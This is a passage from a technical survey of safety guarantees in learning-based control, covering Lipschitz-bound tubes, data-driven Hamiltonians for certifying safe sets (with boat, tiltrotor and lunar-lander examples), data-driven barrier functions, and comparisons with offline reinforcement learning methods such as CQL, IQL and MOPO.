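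The method was tested in about 35 runs per task and compared with the same planner without tubes. In one task, a robot arm had to carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. The arm obeyed this limit in 94% of runs with tubes, 31% with only the ellipsoid constraint, and 25% with neither. In a task with a rope and an obstacle, the figures were 100% with tubes, 69% with only the ellipsoid, and 78% with neither. The ellipsoid alone therefore made little consistent difference, and most of the improvement came from the tubes. In a third task, moving a jointed arm, all three versions obeyed the constraint every time.

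Nath and colleagues calibrate the error of single steps, so they have to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps of the plan, which widens the tube for long plans. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) calibrates whole predicted trajectories, scoring each by its largest error at any step. The resulting limit covers all steps at once, so the failure probability doesn't have to be divided.

### A domain that grows

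In the methods above, the domain or the calibration data are fixed before the robot starts its task, so the robot can't use good routes through unfamiliar states. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) let the model improve during operation. They keep a set of all dynamics that fit the data so far, and the robot only carries out plans that are safe under all of them. As new measurements rule out some of these dynamics, the robot can use more plans.

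The method again requires prior knowledge, in this case a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be. Given that limit, the researchers prove that the robot learns enough in finite time to perform close to the best safe level, and that it stays safe throughout with high probability. The result covers only safe behaviour that the robot can reach by gradually changing what it already knows to be safe. The robot never discovers a safe policy if every intermediate policy would be unsafe.

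## Can the bounds certify safe states and guide safe data collection?

A tube shows that one plan from one starting state is safe. Engineers testing a new aircraft want to know more broadly which combinations of speed, flight angle and rotor position the pilot can still recover from. These combinations form a safe set, which contains every state from which some control keeps the system out of a forbidden region. With a Lipschitz bound, recorded data can certify part of this set, and experiments inside the certified part can then enlarge that part.

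### A function whose sign marks the safe states

Whether a state is safe depends on more than its distance from the forbidden region. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, it can stop within 10 metres. At 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres, so it will hit the wall however hard the driver brakes.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a standard method of safety analysis, calculates this kind of margin for every state. Let g(x) be positive outside the forbidden region and negative inside it, like the distance to the wall. The value function V then gives the closest approach under the best control:

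V(x, t) = the maximum, over all controls, of the smallest g reached during the next t seconds

The state x is safe for t seconds if V(x, t) is at least zero. For the car, with t long enough for it to stop, V is 20 at the lower speed and −10 at the higher one.

The calculation works backwards in time. With no time left, V equals g. Adding an earlier moment of length dt changes V to approximately

V(x, t + dt) = the smaller of g(x) and V(x, t) + dt · H(x, p)

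H(x, p) = the maximum over u of p · f(x, u)

Here f(x, u) is the system's velocity through the state space, and p is the gradient of V, which points in the direction V rises fastest. Their dot product, p · f(x, u), is therefore the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The Hamiltonian, H, is the maximum of this rate over all controls u. If even the best control makes V fall, H is negative and V shrinks as the horizon grows.

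This calculation depends on the dynamics only through H, so a planner that doesn't know f can still do it with a lower bound on H.

### A Hamiltonian from recordings

Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, construct such a bound. Each of their recordings contains a state xᵢ, the control uᵢ applied there and the resulting velocity vᵢ, which they assume to be exact. (Bajelani, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Direct Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Safe Set Computation under Measurement Noise*, extend the method to noisy measurements.)

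To bound H at a state x, take one recording and ask what its control would do at x. By the Lipschitz inequality, the velocity there lies in a ball around vᵢ with radius L · ‖x − xᵢ‖. The worst velocity in this ball is the one displaced from vᵢ directly against p. It improves V at the rate p · vᵢ − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ · ‖p‖. The data-driven Hamiltonian, or DDH, is the best of these worst cases:

DDH(x, p) = the maximum over all recordings i of [ p · vᵢ − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ · ‖p‖ ]

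The DDH never exceeds the true Hamiltonian. For each recording, the true velocity f(x, uᵢ) lies in the ball, so the worst rate in the ball is at most p · f(x, uᵢ). That is at most H(x, p), because uᵢ is only one of the available controls. This holds for every recording, including the best one.

The bound loses accuracy far from the data, where the balls are larger, and when the best control was never recorded, because the maximum covers only recorded controls. Further knowledge of the system can reduce this loss. If physics limits the system's velocity, the worst case need not exceed that limit, however far away the data are. If some of the equations are known, the DDH needs to replace only the unknown ones.

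*Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Ornik, 2019) uses the dynamics at a single point and a bound on how fast they change to look for states that the system can certainly reach. One of its examples is an aircraft in distress.

### A boat above a weir

Let x be a boat's distance upstream of a weir, with the states below 0 forbidden. At full throttle, the boat moves upstream at 0.4 when x = 1 and at 0.7 when x = 2, because the current is stronger near the weir. Suppose L = 1. The margin g is x itself, so safety improves at the boat's upstream speed, and each recording gives a worst rate of its own speed minus the distance to it:

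| Boat's position | Worst rate from recording at 1 | Worst rate from recording at 2 | Data-driven rate | True best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The last column assumes that the true speed at full throttle is 0.1 + 0.3x, which fits both recordings.

The data-driven rate is never negative between 0.6 and 2.7, so a boat that starts at 0.6 can hold its position even in the worst case. A boat beyond 2.7 may drift back, but only as far as 2.7, so every state from 0.6 upwards is safe indefinitely. Over a one-second horizon, the certified set extends down to about 0.38, because a boat that starts there takes a full second to drift to the weir at the worst rate.

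Every position from 0 upwards is actually safe, because the boat can still move upstream at a speed of 0.1 even at the edge of the weir. If the engineer knew that L = 0.3 was a valid bound, the recordings would be enough to prove this.

### Why the certified set lies inside the true one

The DDH gives a lower bound on one rate at one state, but safety depends on a whole trajectory. To extend the bound to trajectories, we can compare two backward calculations, one using the true H and the other using the DDH. Both start from g. At each step, the DDH calculation adds a smaller or equal rate to a function that was already no higher, so the resulting data-driven value stays at or below the true V. Wherever the data-driven value is at least zero, the true value is too, and the state is safe.

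In continuous time, V can have kinks where it has no gradient, so the proof needs more care. Choi and colleagues describe the DDH calculation as a game in which the planner picks a recorded control and an opponent then picks any velocity in the corresponding ball. The real system's velocity is always one of the opponent's options, so the real outcome can't be worse than the outcome of the game. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (Liu, Cho and Choi, 2026) gives a shorter proof that compares the two equations directly.

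A numerical solver must also preserve the ordering. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that this requires a monotone scheme, in which raising a value at one step never lowers a value at the next. In one of the paper's tests of the data-driven Hamiltonian, the solver settings broke the condition that ensures monotonicity for 7% of the states in the reported region. The resulting set still contained no unsafe state, but the theorem alone did not guarantee that.

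The calculation also provides a controller, which at each state applies the recorded control that attains the maximum in the DDH. As the real system moves under this controller, the data-driven value improves at least as fast as the DDH predicts. The controller may have to switch back and forth between recorded controls, which can make a real machine shake.

A set computed for one second certifies safety for only one second. To extend the guarantee, Choi and colleagues add a target region where a known backup controller can hold the system forever. They look for states from which the system can reach the target without entering the forbidden region. The backup controller takes over once the system arrives.

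### How much of the safe set the data recover

Choi and colleagues first tested the method on randomly generated systems with two state variables and two controls. All the certified sets lay inside the true safe set. They were generally larger when the Lipschitz bounds were tighter or the dataset was bigger.

Oh and colleagues measured how much the DDH leaves out. They gave it a Lipschitz constant calculated from the true dynamics, an advantage that no real user would have:

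| Test, each with two state variables | Recordings | Lipschitz constant | Share of true safe set certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within limits on one variable for 1 second | 100 | 2.42 | 51.3% |
| Reach a small disc within 0.5 seconds without leaving a square | 50 | 6.63 | 11.4% |

Their own method, which replaces the balls with regions from a statistical model, recovered up to 78.8% and 92.4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Lipschitz bound, because their method can also choose controls that are absent from the data. The 78.8% figure also has only 50% confidence. At 99.9% confidence, the figure was 68.3%, still well above the DDH's 51.3%.

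### Growing the set from inside

If the certified set is too small, the engineer needs more data from outside it or near its edge, where experiments are most dangerous. The boat's crew can collect this data safely, without ever leaving the set certified at the time. At first the set begins at 0.6, so they go there and measure a speed of 0.28 at full throttle. With L = 1, this measurement certifies every position down to 0.6 − 0.28 = 0.32. At 0.32 they measure 0.196, which extends the set to 0.124. At 0.124 they measure about 0.137, which extends it past the weir, so the whole true safe set is now certified.

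Each measurement moves the edge by the measured speed divided by L. Progress is therefore slower where the system can move inwards only slowly, or when L is a loose bound. With L = 5, the same two recordings certify positions only from 0.92 upwards, and the crew would need 22 measurements at the edge instead of three.

Choi and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It begins with the target region and its backup controller, and then repeats these steps:

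1. Choose starting states inside the current certified set, near its edge.
2. Run the system from each of them and record states, controls and velocities.
3. Recompute the certified set with the new recordings.
4. Discard recordings that never attained the maximum in the DDH during this computation, since they had no effect on the result.

During an experiment, the backup controller acts whenever the system is inside the target region. Outside it, the experimenter may apply any control while the data-driven value is above a small threshold. Once the value falls below the threshold, the safety controller takes over and keeps the system inside the certified set. This rule provably keeps every experiment out of the forbidden region if the Lipschitz bound is valid and the backup controller holds the system in the target region. Engineers must therefore establish some safety by other means before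 they begin.

### The tiltrotor

The main test used a simulated XV-15, an experimental aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The transition is risky because the balance between rotor thrust and wing lift keeps shifting, and airflow from the rotors affects the airframe in ways that are hard to model. Test pilots therefore explore a new aircraft's flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it can fly safely) in small steps.

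The state consisted of airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt, and the controls were thrust, angle of attack and the rate of tilt. The flight path had to stay within 15 degrees of horizontal, and airspeed had to stay above a minimum that rose from 5 metres per second near hover to 50 in cruise. The target region surrounded a corridor of steady flight conditions between hover and cruise, and the backup controller could keep the aircraft there. The algorithm had a model of how the rotor tilt responded to its control, but not of how airspeed and flight path would change.

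Choi and colleagues ran 50 one-second flights in the first round and 20 in each later round, using random controls where the rules allowed them. After 20 rounds, the certified set covered 51.6% of the true safe set's volume. Every intermediate certified set lay inside the true safe set, and no flight broke the safety limits. The flights totaled just over seven minutes and produced 43,000 recordings, which the discarding step reduced to 4,294.

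The algorithm certified about half of the envelope without an equation for the aerodynamics. However, the guarantee depends on bounds on the aircraft's sensitivity that the researchers estimated from earlier flight data. They could compare the result with the true safe set because they used a simulator, a check that a flight-test team could not make. The algorithm has no rule for when to stop, and they found that its efficiency depended strongly on how they chose the starting states and exploratory controls.

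### What the calculation costs

Evaluating the DDH at one state requires comparing every recording, and each comparison involves a distance, so the computation time grows in proportion to both the number of recordings and the number of state variables. This growth is manageable, but the number of states at which the solver must evaluate the DDH is an obstacle.

The tiltrotor grid had 191 × 50 × 101 points, or nearly a million. With about 5,000 recordings, a single time step required almost five billion comparisons. Each round took around 40 minutes on a fast graphics processor, or about 13 hours for all 20 rounds. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six.

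A neural network can represent V without a grid. Strong and colleagues do this when they use the DDH to find low-cost controls for a system with six state variables. But a network only approximates the solution, so it may label an unsafe state as safe.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated lunar lander, also with six state variables. They assumed the form of its equations but left three ratios of thrust to mass or inertia unknown, so they could replace the Lipschitz bound with a statistical bound on those ratios. They trained one network with this cautious Hamiltonian and another with the true one. They then drew 1,000 starting states from each network's safe set and ran the lander for four seconds from each state. The lander stayed within its limits in 981 runs with the cautious Hamiltonian and 946 with the true one.

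With an exact solution for the true Hamiltonian, all 1,000 runs should have succeeded, so the 54 failures came from numerical approximation, not from uncertainty about the dynamics. Caution about the dynamics seems to have compensated for some of this error, but 19 runs still failed. The authors acknowledge that the containment guarantee does not automatically apply to a neural solution and propose checking or calibrating the network afterwards.

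### Barrier functions over a triangulated dataset

A barrier function certifies a safe set without a backward calculation. It is a function W of the state such that the set where W ≤ 0 contains no forbidden states and the system can always remain in it. For a system that moves in steps, it is enough that some control satisfies

W(next state) ≤ γ · W(current state), where γ ≥ 0

If W is zero or negative now, it will stay that way at every future step. Outside the set, where W is positive, a large γ makes the condition easy to satisfy. We want this because states outside the set don't have to be safe.

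The condition must hold at every state, but the data cover only some of them. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* closes this gap by connecting the recorded states into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. W is flat over each triangle, so its values at the corners determine it everywhere. The method checks a stricter condition at each corner:

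W(recorded next state) − γ · W(recorded state) + b · L · c < 0

Here b is the steepest slope of W, L is the Lipschitz bound on the dynamics, and c is the largest distance between corners of the triangle, including any difference in their controls. From a state inside the triangle, the system's next state differs from the matching weighted average of the corners' next states by at most L · c. The values of W at these two points therefore differ by at most b · L · c, which the extra term covers. If the stricter condition holds at the corners, the original one holds throughout the triangle.

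Each triangle has its own c, so the data need to be dense only where the condition is hard to meet. Older methods use the same spacing everywhere, so the hardest region determines how dense all the data must be.

The margin also limits which sets the method can find. W is zero on the edge of the set, so W at the next state must be below −b · L · c. Since W changes by at most b per unit of distance, a recorded state on the edge must move more than L · c inwards in one step. The method therefore cannot certify a set if the system can only move along its edge, even if that set is safe. In the paper's nonlinear test, the grid spacing was 0.02 and L was 4.05, which makes L · c about 0.11 in a square 2 units wide.

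The tests used small systems with two state variables. A test on a nonlinear system without control used 10,201 transitions. The certified set was larger than the one a standard method derived from the known equations, so the standard method was also conservative. A test on a linear system with control needed 9,261 transitions (21 controls at each of 441 states), and its certified set came close to the largest possible one.

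The researchers also tried adaptive sampling on a linear system without control. They started from a coarse grid and added points, first where the condition was hardest to satisfy, then along the edge of the growing set. With 453 transitions, the certified set again approached the largest possible one. They had used 441 transitions on a uniform grid for the same system, so this test doesn't show that adaptive sampling saves data.

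Finding W is a non-convex problem. The method solves it through a series of convex problems, which can produce a smaller set than the best available, or an empty set. Building the triangles becomes difficult beyond about six dimensions, although newer algorithms can handle up to 17.

### Exploring until a plan is nearly optimal

Engineers usually want a system to do a task well, not just stay safe, so mapping the whole safe set would waste experiments on states that no good plan visits. Prajapat and colleagues address this with the method introduced at the end of the previous section. The method keeps a set of all dynamics that fit the data so far.

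They build this set with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state, with an uncertainty width w, for every state and control. If the irregularity of the dynamics has a known limit, the true dynamics lie within these widths everywhere with high probability. A policy is pessimistically safe if it obeys all constraints and returns to a known safe set under every dynamics model that fits the data. It is optimistically safe if it does so, with a small margin, under at least one such model. The robot carries out only pessimistically safe policies and uses optimistically safe ones to decide what is worth learning.

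To explore, the planner looks for a pessimistically safe policy that would visit a highly uncertain state under at least one of the possible dynamics. The real robot's dynamics may differ, so it may never reach that state, but the run is informative either way. If the robot stays close to the predicted path, it reaches the uncertain region and measures it. If it strays far from the path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the robot has taken a measurement there.

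For this argument to work, the planner has to aim for more uncertainty than it needs to find. Suppose that a measurement counts as informative if w is at least ε_c. Without noise, the planner must aim for a width of at least

ε_d = ε_c · [ 1 + L_w · (1 + (L + L_w) + (L + L_w)² + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)) ]

where H is the number of steps, L bounds how fast the dynamics change with the state under the policy, and L_w does the same for the width. The sum limits how far the real and predicted paths can separate if the model is accurate to ε_c all along the real path. With L = 1 and L_w = 0.5, ε_d is about 7.6 times ε_c for five steps and 58 times for ten. Exploration ends when no pessimistically safe policy can reach a width of ε_d. Long horizons therefore leave much more uncertainty unexplored, unless ε_c is very small.

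When there is a reward to maximise, the method can stop much earlier. It solves two planning problems after each update:

- The optimistic problem finds the highest return that any optimistically safe policy could earn under any of the possible dynamics. No policy that is truly safe with the required margin can earn more than this.
- The pessimistic problem finds the pessimistically safe policy with the highest guaranteed return. It takes the return under the average model and subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty along the route, weighted by Lipschitz constants much as CGRL weights its jumps.

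The method stops when the optimistic and guaranteed returns are within a chosen tolerance of each other. Suppose the tolerance is 1, the optimistic return is 10 and the guaranteed return is 7. The robot has to keep exploring. If new data change the returns to 9.2 and 8.5, it can stop, because the pessimistic policy earns at least 8.5 and no competing safe policy can earn more than 9.2. The dynamics may still be uncertain in places that neither plan visits. The test that compares CGRL's guarantee with the upper limits of other plans uses the same logic, but here the robot can collect data to narrow the gap.

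While the gap remains too wide, the planner prioritizes informative states near the optimistic route. The robot updates its model as soon as it has an informative measurement, then replans from its current state. It can always return safely to the known safe set but normally doesn't need to, so nobody has to reset it between experiments.

Prajapat and colleagues show that, for very smooth dynamics, the number of samples the method needs before it stops grows roughly as 1/ε² times a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerance and the power rises with the number of state variables. They also prove a lower bound of the same general form for any algorithm, though with a smaller power of the logarithm.

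In simulation, the method controlled a drone with six state variables, which had to follow a heart-shaped path, and a racing car with four. The baselines were a controller that never learned and one that explored at random first and optimised afterwards. Over ten runs of each task, the method's total deviation from a controller that knew the dynamics exactly was about a tenth of the baselines'. For the car, it computed each sequence of controls in about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

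The near-optimality result requires the robot to start in a known safe set where it can steer between any two states and where the model is already accurate. The guarantee on returns covers only a finite horizon, and the sampling bound grows exponentially with that horizon when L is above 1.

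## How does worst-case control compare with ordinary reinforcement learning?

Most offline reinforcement learning keeps the learner close to the recorded actions instead of calculating how wrong a prediction may be. The user sets the strength of this constraint by trial and error. This approach needs much less prior knowledge than a worst-case bound, but it depends more on whether the recorded actions were good.

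### Penalising and imitating

Many offline methods learn a function Q(x, u), which estimates the return from taking action u in state x and acting well afterwards. They train it towards a target calculated from each recorded transition:

target for Q(x, u) = reward + discount · (the highest Q(next state, u′) over all actions u′)

The discount is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum causes errors because most of the actions u′ are not in the data, even though the next state is. If Q is too high for one of these unseen actions, the maximum selects it, and the error carries back into the value of the recorded action.

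Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training error:

penalty = α · (average Q of the actions the policy prefers − average Q of the recorded actions)

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value, Q, of unseen actions that look attractive. If the weight on this penalty, α, is large enough, the policy's estimated value at the recorded states is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The α required depends on how often the data contain each state and on how random the system is. The basic proof also assumes that the data include every action at every recorded state, which is impossible for continuous controls. In practice, users choose α or a related setting.

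A stronger penalty is not always safer. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the α that best keeps a policy near its data may not give the best decisions, because a very strong penalty can lower Q everywhere and shrink the differences between good and bad actions. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) argues that existing penalties identify unseen actions poorly and may suppress useful ones. Its method predicts where an unseen action leads and penalises only those that look harmful.

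*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates an unseen action during training. It replaces the maximum over actions with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. If the recorded actions in a state have values 1, 2 and 6, their mean is 3, but their expectile at level 0.9 is about 5.2. The final policy imitates the recorded actions and gives the better ones more weight.

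*Flow Q-Learning* (FQL; Park, Li and Levine, 2025) trains one network to imitate the recorded actions and a second to choose actions with a high Q-value. The second network's loss includes a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its action and the first network's. The user tunes the coefficient of this penalty for each dataset.

These methods measure how unusual an action is, while a Lipschitz bound limits how far its outcome can differ from a recorded one. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) partly connects the two ideas. It lets the learner consider actions within a small distance of the recorded ones and assumes that the learned Q has a Lipschitz constant. This limits how much the extra actions can inflate Q compared with training on recorded actions alone. But the constant describes the learned function, not the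 real system, so the result does not bound the error in Q itself. The paper's separate guarantee on the policy's return also assumes Lipschitz dynamics, but it contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no usable number.

### A penalty that could be a bound

The offline method closest to CGRL is MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, built around a learned model of the dynamics. It trains a policy inside the model but reduces every reward:

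reduced reward = r(x, u) − λ · e(x, u)

Here e(x, u) is an upper limit on the model's error, which for deterministic dynamics can be measured as the distance between the predicted and the true next state. If λ is the discount times a Lipschitz bound on the policy's true value function, the policy's return in the model, computed with the reduced rewards, never exceeds its return in the real system. CGRL's penalties have the same form, with L_Q as the Lipschitz bound on future rewards and the length of a jump in place of the model error. The limit that Knuth and colleagues derived for a learned model could serve as e within the trusted domain.

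Yu and colleagues did not use such a limit. They thought it was generally impossible to verify the Lipschitz assumption on the value function in their setting, so they preferred a version of the theorem that needs only bounded rewards. They estimated e by training several networks and taking the largest uncertainty that any of them predicted. They wrote that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they left λ for the user to choose.

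Even so, penalising estimated error instead of unfamiliarity lets a policy go beyond its data. In one test, the data came from a simulated robot learning to run, and the new task rewarded it for jumping as well. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO averaged 4,017, and the same method without the penalty averaged 2,971. The best of the three methods that stayed close to the recorded actions averaged 1,070.

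### Adding a running cost

The DDH gets its error limit from a Lipschitz bound on the dynamics, whereas MOPO has to estimate one. Choi and colleagues built the DDH for safety problems, where only the closest approach to danger matters, and left other control problems for later work. Many of those problems involve costs that add up over time, such as fuel or distance from a target. Strong and colleagues extended the DDH to these running costs in October 2026.

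Let V(x) be the lowest total cost achievable from state x, and let c(x, u) be the running cost, which the planner knows. The Hamiltonian becomes

H(x, p) = the minimum over u of [ p · f(x, u) + c(x, u) ]

As before, p is the gradient of V, and the first term is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The second term is the cost incurred at that moment. When f is unknown, the planner again assumes the worst velocity that each recording allows:

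DDH(x, p) = the minimum over all recordings i of [ p · vᵢ + L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ · ‖p‖ + c(x, uᵢ) ]

The Lipschitz term now has a plus sign because the planner minimises cost, so the worst case is a high cost. The DDH is never below the true Hamiltonian. Solving the control problem with the DDH gives a value that is never below the true lowest cost, and a controller that applies the minimising control never incurs more than this value, which is the cost equivalent of a guaranteed return.

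The DDH treats each recording separately and so avoids the non-convex game that led Khattabi and colleagues not to address the worst case. Its result is looser than it could be because it never uses one recording to rule out velocities that another allows.

In this form, the controller can only repeat recorded controls. Strong and colleagues therefore also search over other controls, using a second Lipschitz constant for the effect of changing the control. Suppose that x = 1, p = 2, the running cost is x² + u² and both constants are 1. The only recording, at 0.9, has control −2 and velocity −2. There are two obvious candidates:

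| Control at x = 1 | Worst velocity | Bound on the Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| −2, as recorded | −2 + 0.1 = −1.9 | 2 · (−1.9) + 1 + 4 = 1.2 |
| −1, never tried | −2 + 0.1 + 1 = −0.9 | 2 · (−0.9) + 1 + 1 = 0.2 |

The untried control gives the better guarantee, even after allowing for its unknown effect. CQL would penalize it simply because it is not in the data. To save computation, Strong and colleagues run this wider search only for the recordings with the best initial bounds, usually ten.

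### Training on fictitious worst cases

For systems with many state variables, Strong and colleagues represent V with a neural network. In a problem with discounting and no fixed end, V must satisfy DDH(x, gradient of V) = γ · V(x) at every state, where γ is the discount rate. For the six-dimensional lander described below, the training works as follows:

1. Draw 25,000 random states from the whole state space. At each one, calculate V and its gradient from the network, then the DDH. The difference between the DDH and γ · V is the first part of the training error.
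2. After 5,000 rounds, begin generating fictitious runs, 25,000 at a time, and replace them every 240 rounds. At each moment of a run, the DDH supplies a control and the worst velocity for that control. The run follows this velocity for 0.02 seconds, then repeats the calculation.
3. Add up the discounted running cost along each run, then add the network's discounted estimate of the cost still to come. The runs last half a second at first and four seconds later in training.
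4. Compare this total with the network's value for the run's starting state. The difference is the second part of the training error and has three times the weight of the first.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the combined error, then start again. The full training takes 40,000 rounds, a little over an hour on one graphics processor.

The first part of the error only measures whether V is consistent with itself at each point, so corrections spread slowly between regions. The fictitious runs spread cost information over longer distances, without a simulator or a fitted model of the dynamics. Standard Q-learning calculates targets only from recorded transitions, but the DDH gives a training signal at any state, however far from the data.

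The ceiling on cost applies to the exact value function, so a number read from the trained network is not a certified limit.

### Random data and expert data

Strong and colleagues first compared the methods on a linear-quadratic problem, in which the dynamics are linear and the cost is a sum of squares. A standard formula gives the optimal controller here, so they could measure exactly how far each method fell short of it. The first state variable changes at a rate equal to the second state variable plus the first control, and the second state variable changes at a rate equal to the second control. Each run lasts two seconds, and the optimal controller's average cost over 1,000 starting states is 2.96.

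They prepared four kinds of data. Two came from the optimal controller, with and without random noise added to its controls. A third came from trajectories with random controls, and the fourth from states and controls drawn independently at random. The table shows how many samples each method needed to come within 2% of the optimal cost. Where a method had not done so with 20,000 samples, it shows how far above the optimum the method remained:

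| Data | DDH | CQL | IQL | FQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | about 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Optimal with noise | about 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9% above |
| Random trajectories | 1,000 | 13% above | 26% above | 61% above |
| Uniform random | 75 | 6% above | 80% above | 6% above |

The DDH did best on the data with the worst recorded actions. Strong and colleagues suggest that it uses every recording as evidence of how the system responds, whether or not the action was good. An offline method that stays close to the recorded actions does better when an expert chose them than when they are random.

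This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The researchers tuned FQL's imitation coefficient separately for each dataset and chose 10 for optimal data and 0.01 for random trajectories. Even with a coefficient a thousand times smaller, FQL was 61% above the optimum on the random trajectories. For the uniform random data, the best coefficient was 0.001, the smallest they tried, so imitating the recorded actions even less might have helped there.

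With optimal data, the DDH had the opposite problem, because 500 samples are only two and a half trajectories and show little about what other controls would do. Its average cost was 4.62, while CQL was within 1% of the optimum. The optimal control here is also a linear function of the state, a pattern that networks extrapolate well but a worst-case bound cannot use.

The DDH also had much more prior knowledge than the offline methods. The version in the table knew the absolute value of every entry in the two matrices that define the system, so only the signs were missing. Strong and colleagues therefore also tested a version that knew just two numbers, a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the state and another of 1 for the control. The average costs were:

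| Data | Samples | DDH, matrices up to sign | DDH, two constants | CQL | IQL | FQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 500 | 5.11 | 6.09 | 17.05 | 13.36 | 18.29 |
| Random trajectories | 1,000 | 2.98 | 3.26 | 15.80 | 10.24 | 9.96 |
| Random trajectories | 20,000 | 2.96 | 3.03 | 3.35 | 3.74 | 4.76 |
| Uniform random | 50 | 3.11 | 4.10 | 11.39 | 40.23 | 24.16 |
| Uniform random | 500 | 2.97 | 3.22 | 7.14 | 14.16 | 3.38 |
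| Uniform random | 20,000 | 2.96 | 3.02 | 3.14 | 5.34 | 3.14 |

The advantage on random data therefore doesn't depend on knowing the matrices, although knowing them greatly reduces the number of samples needed. The search over untried controls also matters. Without it, the version with two constants fell behind FQL on uniform random data starting at 400 samples and behind CQL starting at 1,000, and regained a small lead only at 20,000.

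Two online algorithms, which collect their own data by acting in the system, also used far more experience. Soft actor-critic (SAC) took 50,000 steps and proximal policy optimization (PPO) took 526,000, but neither matched the 2.98 that the DDH reached with 1,000 transitions from random trajectories. SAC and PPO were each trained only once, so their exact numbers could change with another run.

Strong and colleagues left out methods that exploit linearity, which would need only a few transitions here, because they wanted to compare techniques that also work for nonlinear systems.

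### The lunar lander

The second test used a nonlinear simulated lander with one main thruster and two side thrusters. Its six state variables are its two position coordinates, its tilt angle and their rates of change. The lander has to come to rest upright at a target point. The running cost grows with the lander's distance from that state and with the difference between its thrust and the thrust it needs to hover.

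The DDH, CQL and FQL learned from the same 30,000 samples, drawn uniformly at random from all states and controls. The DDH also had a matrix that limits how strongly each state variable can affect each component of the velocity, which the researchers derived from the lander's true equations. Its best version knew in addition that the position and angle change at exactly the rates given by the other three variables. The table gives average costs over 20,000 starting states:

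| Controller | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Trajectory optimisation with the true dynamics | 1.50 |
| Replanning with a fitted model | 1.52 or 1.54 |
| Neural value function, true Hamiltonian | 1.54 |
| Neural value function, DDH | 1.62 |
| DDH, without the known rates | 1.71 |
| DDH, without fictitious runs | 2.37 |

The DDH's gap to the reference was 0.12, which is 67% smaller than FQL's and 72% smaller than CQL's. With 1,000 samples, it did better than either of them did with all 30,000. SAC needed 1.1 million steps to match the DDH's result from 30,000 samples, about 37 times as many, and PPO needed 69 million.

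These ratios come from conditions that suit the DDH. In the linear-quadratic test, it needed fewer samples with uniform random data than with any other kind tested, and Strong and colleagues used only uniform random data on the lander. Such data is hard to collect from a real machine, because someone would have to put the machine into thousands of arbitrary states, including fast spins and steep tilts.

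### The price of caution

The lander results give a rough estimate of how much worst-case reasoning reduced performance. With the true Hamiltonian, the neural value function gave an average cost of 1.54. Replacing that Hamiltonian with the DDH raised the cost by 0.08, or about 5%. This is a small increase for a controller that had no equations for the dynamics, but the controller did have good sensitivity bounds. Strong and colleagues warn that with a single Lipschitz constant, the set of possible velocities can become too large to be useful, especially in systems with many state variables.

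Caution can reduce return far more when the best action is missing from the data. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. The data contain many plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time, and none of the second. A sufficiently cautious learner plays the first machine forever. Their alternative trains many models that fit the data and maximises the average return across them instead of the worst. Once deployed, the resulting policy briefly tries the second machine, then stays with whichever pays more. If the second machine is better, the policy gains much more than the little it would have lost by trying a worse one.

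In tests on 33 standard datasets, their method was among the best on 5 of the 11 with low-quality data, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow data of medium quality. On 12 datasets of simulated walking and running robots, a strong penalty for uncertainty lowered the average score from 80.1 to 57.4, but on one of those datasets, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Averaging over models also gives no protection if the real system is one of the bad cases, and it requires judging how likely each model is.

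An ordinary fitted model did better than worst-case control on the lander, which is the most awkward result for the worst-case approach. Strong and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the dynamics from the same 30,000 samples, which took less than five minutes, and then replanned as if the network were exact. This controller came within 0.02 to 0.04 of the reference, depending on its computing budget. It needs more computation during flight because it solves an optimisation problem each time it replans. The faster version replanned every 60 milliseconds and typically took 57 milliseconds to do so. The DDH controller only evaluates the network's gradient and compares the recordings.

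The fitted model has no guaranteed limit on its error away from the data, but this test was unlikely to expose that weakness because the samples covered the whole state space evenly. In puddle world, a fitted approximator also performed well until the researchers deleted the data from the puddle. The lander experiment therefore shows that a controller can perform well on average without a guarantee when the data are plentiful and evenly spread. To measure how much the guarantee helps, one would have to remove part of the lander's data and rerun both controllers.

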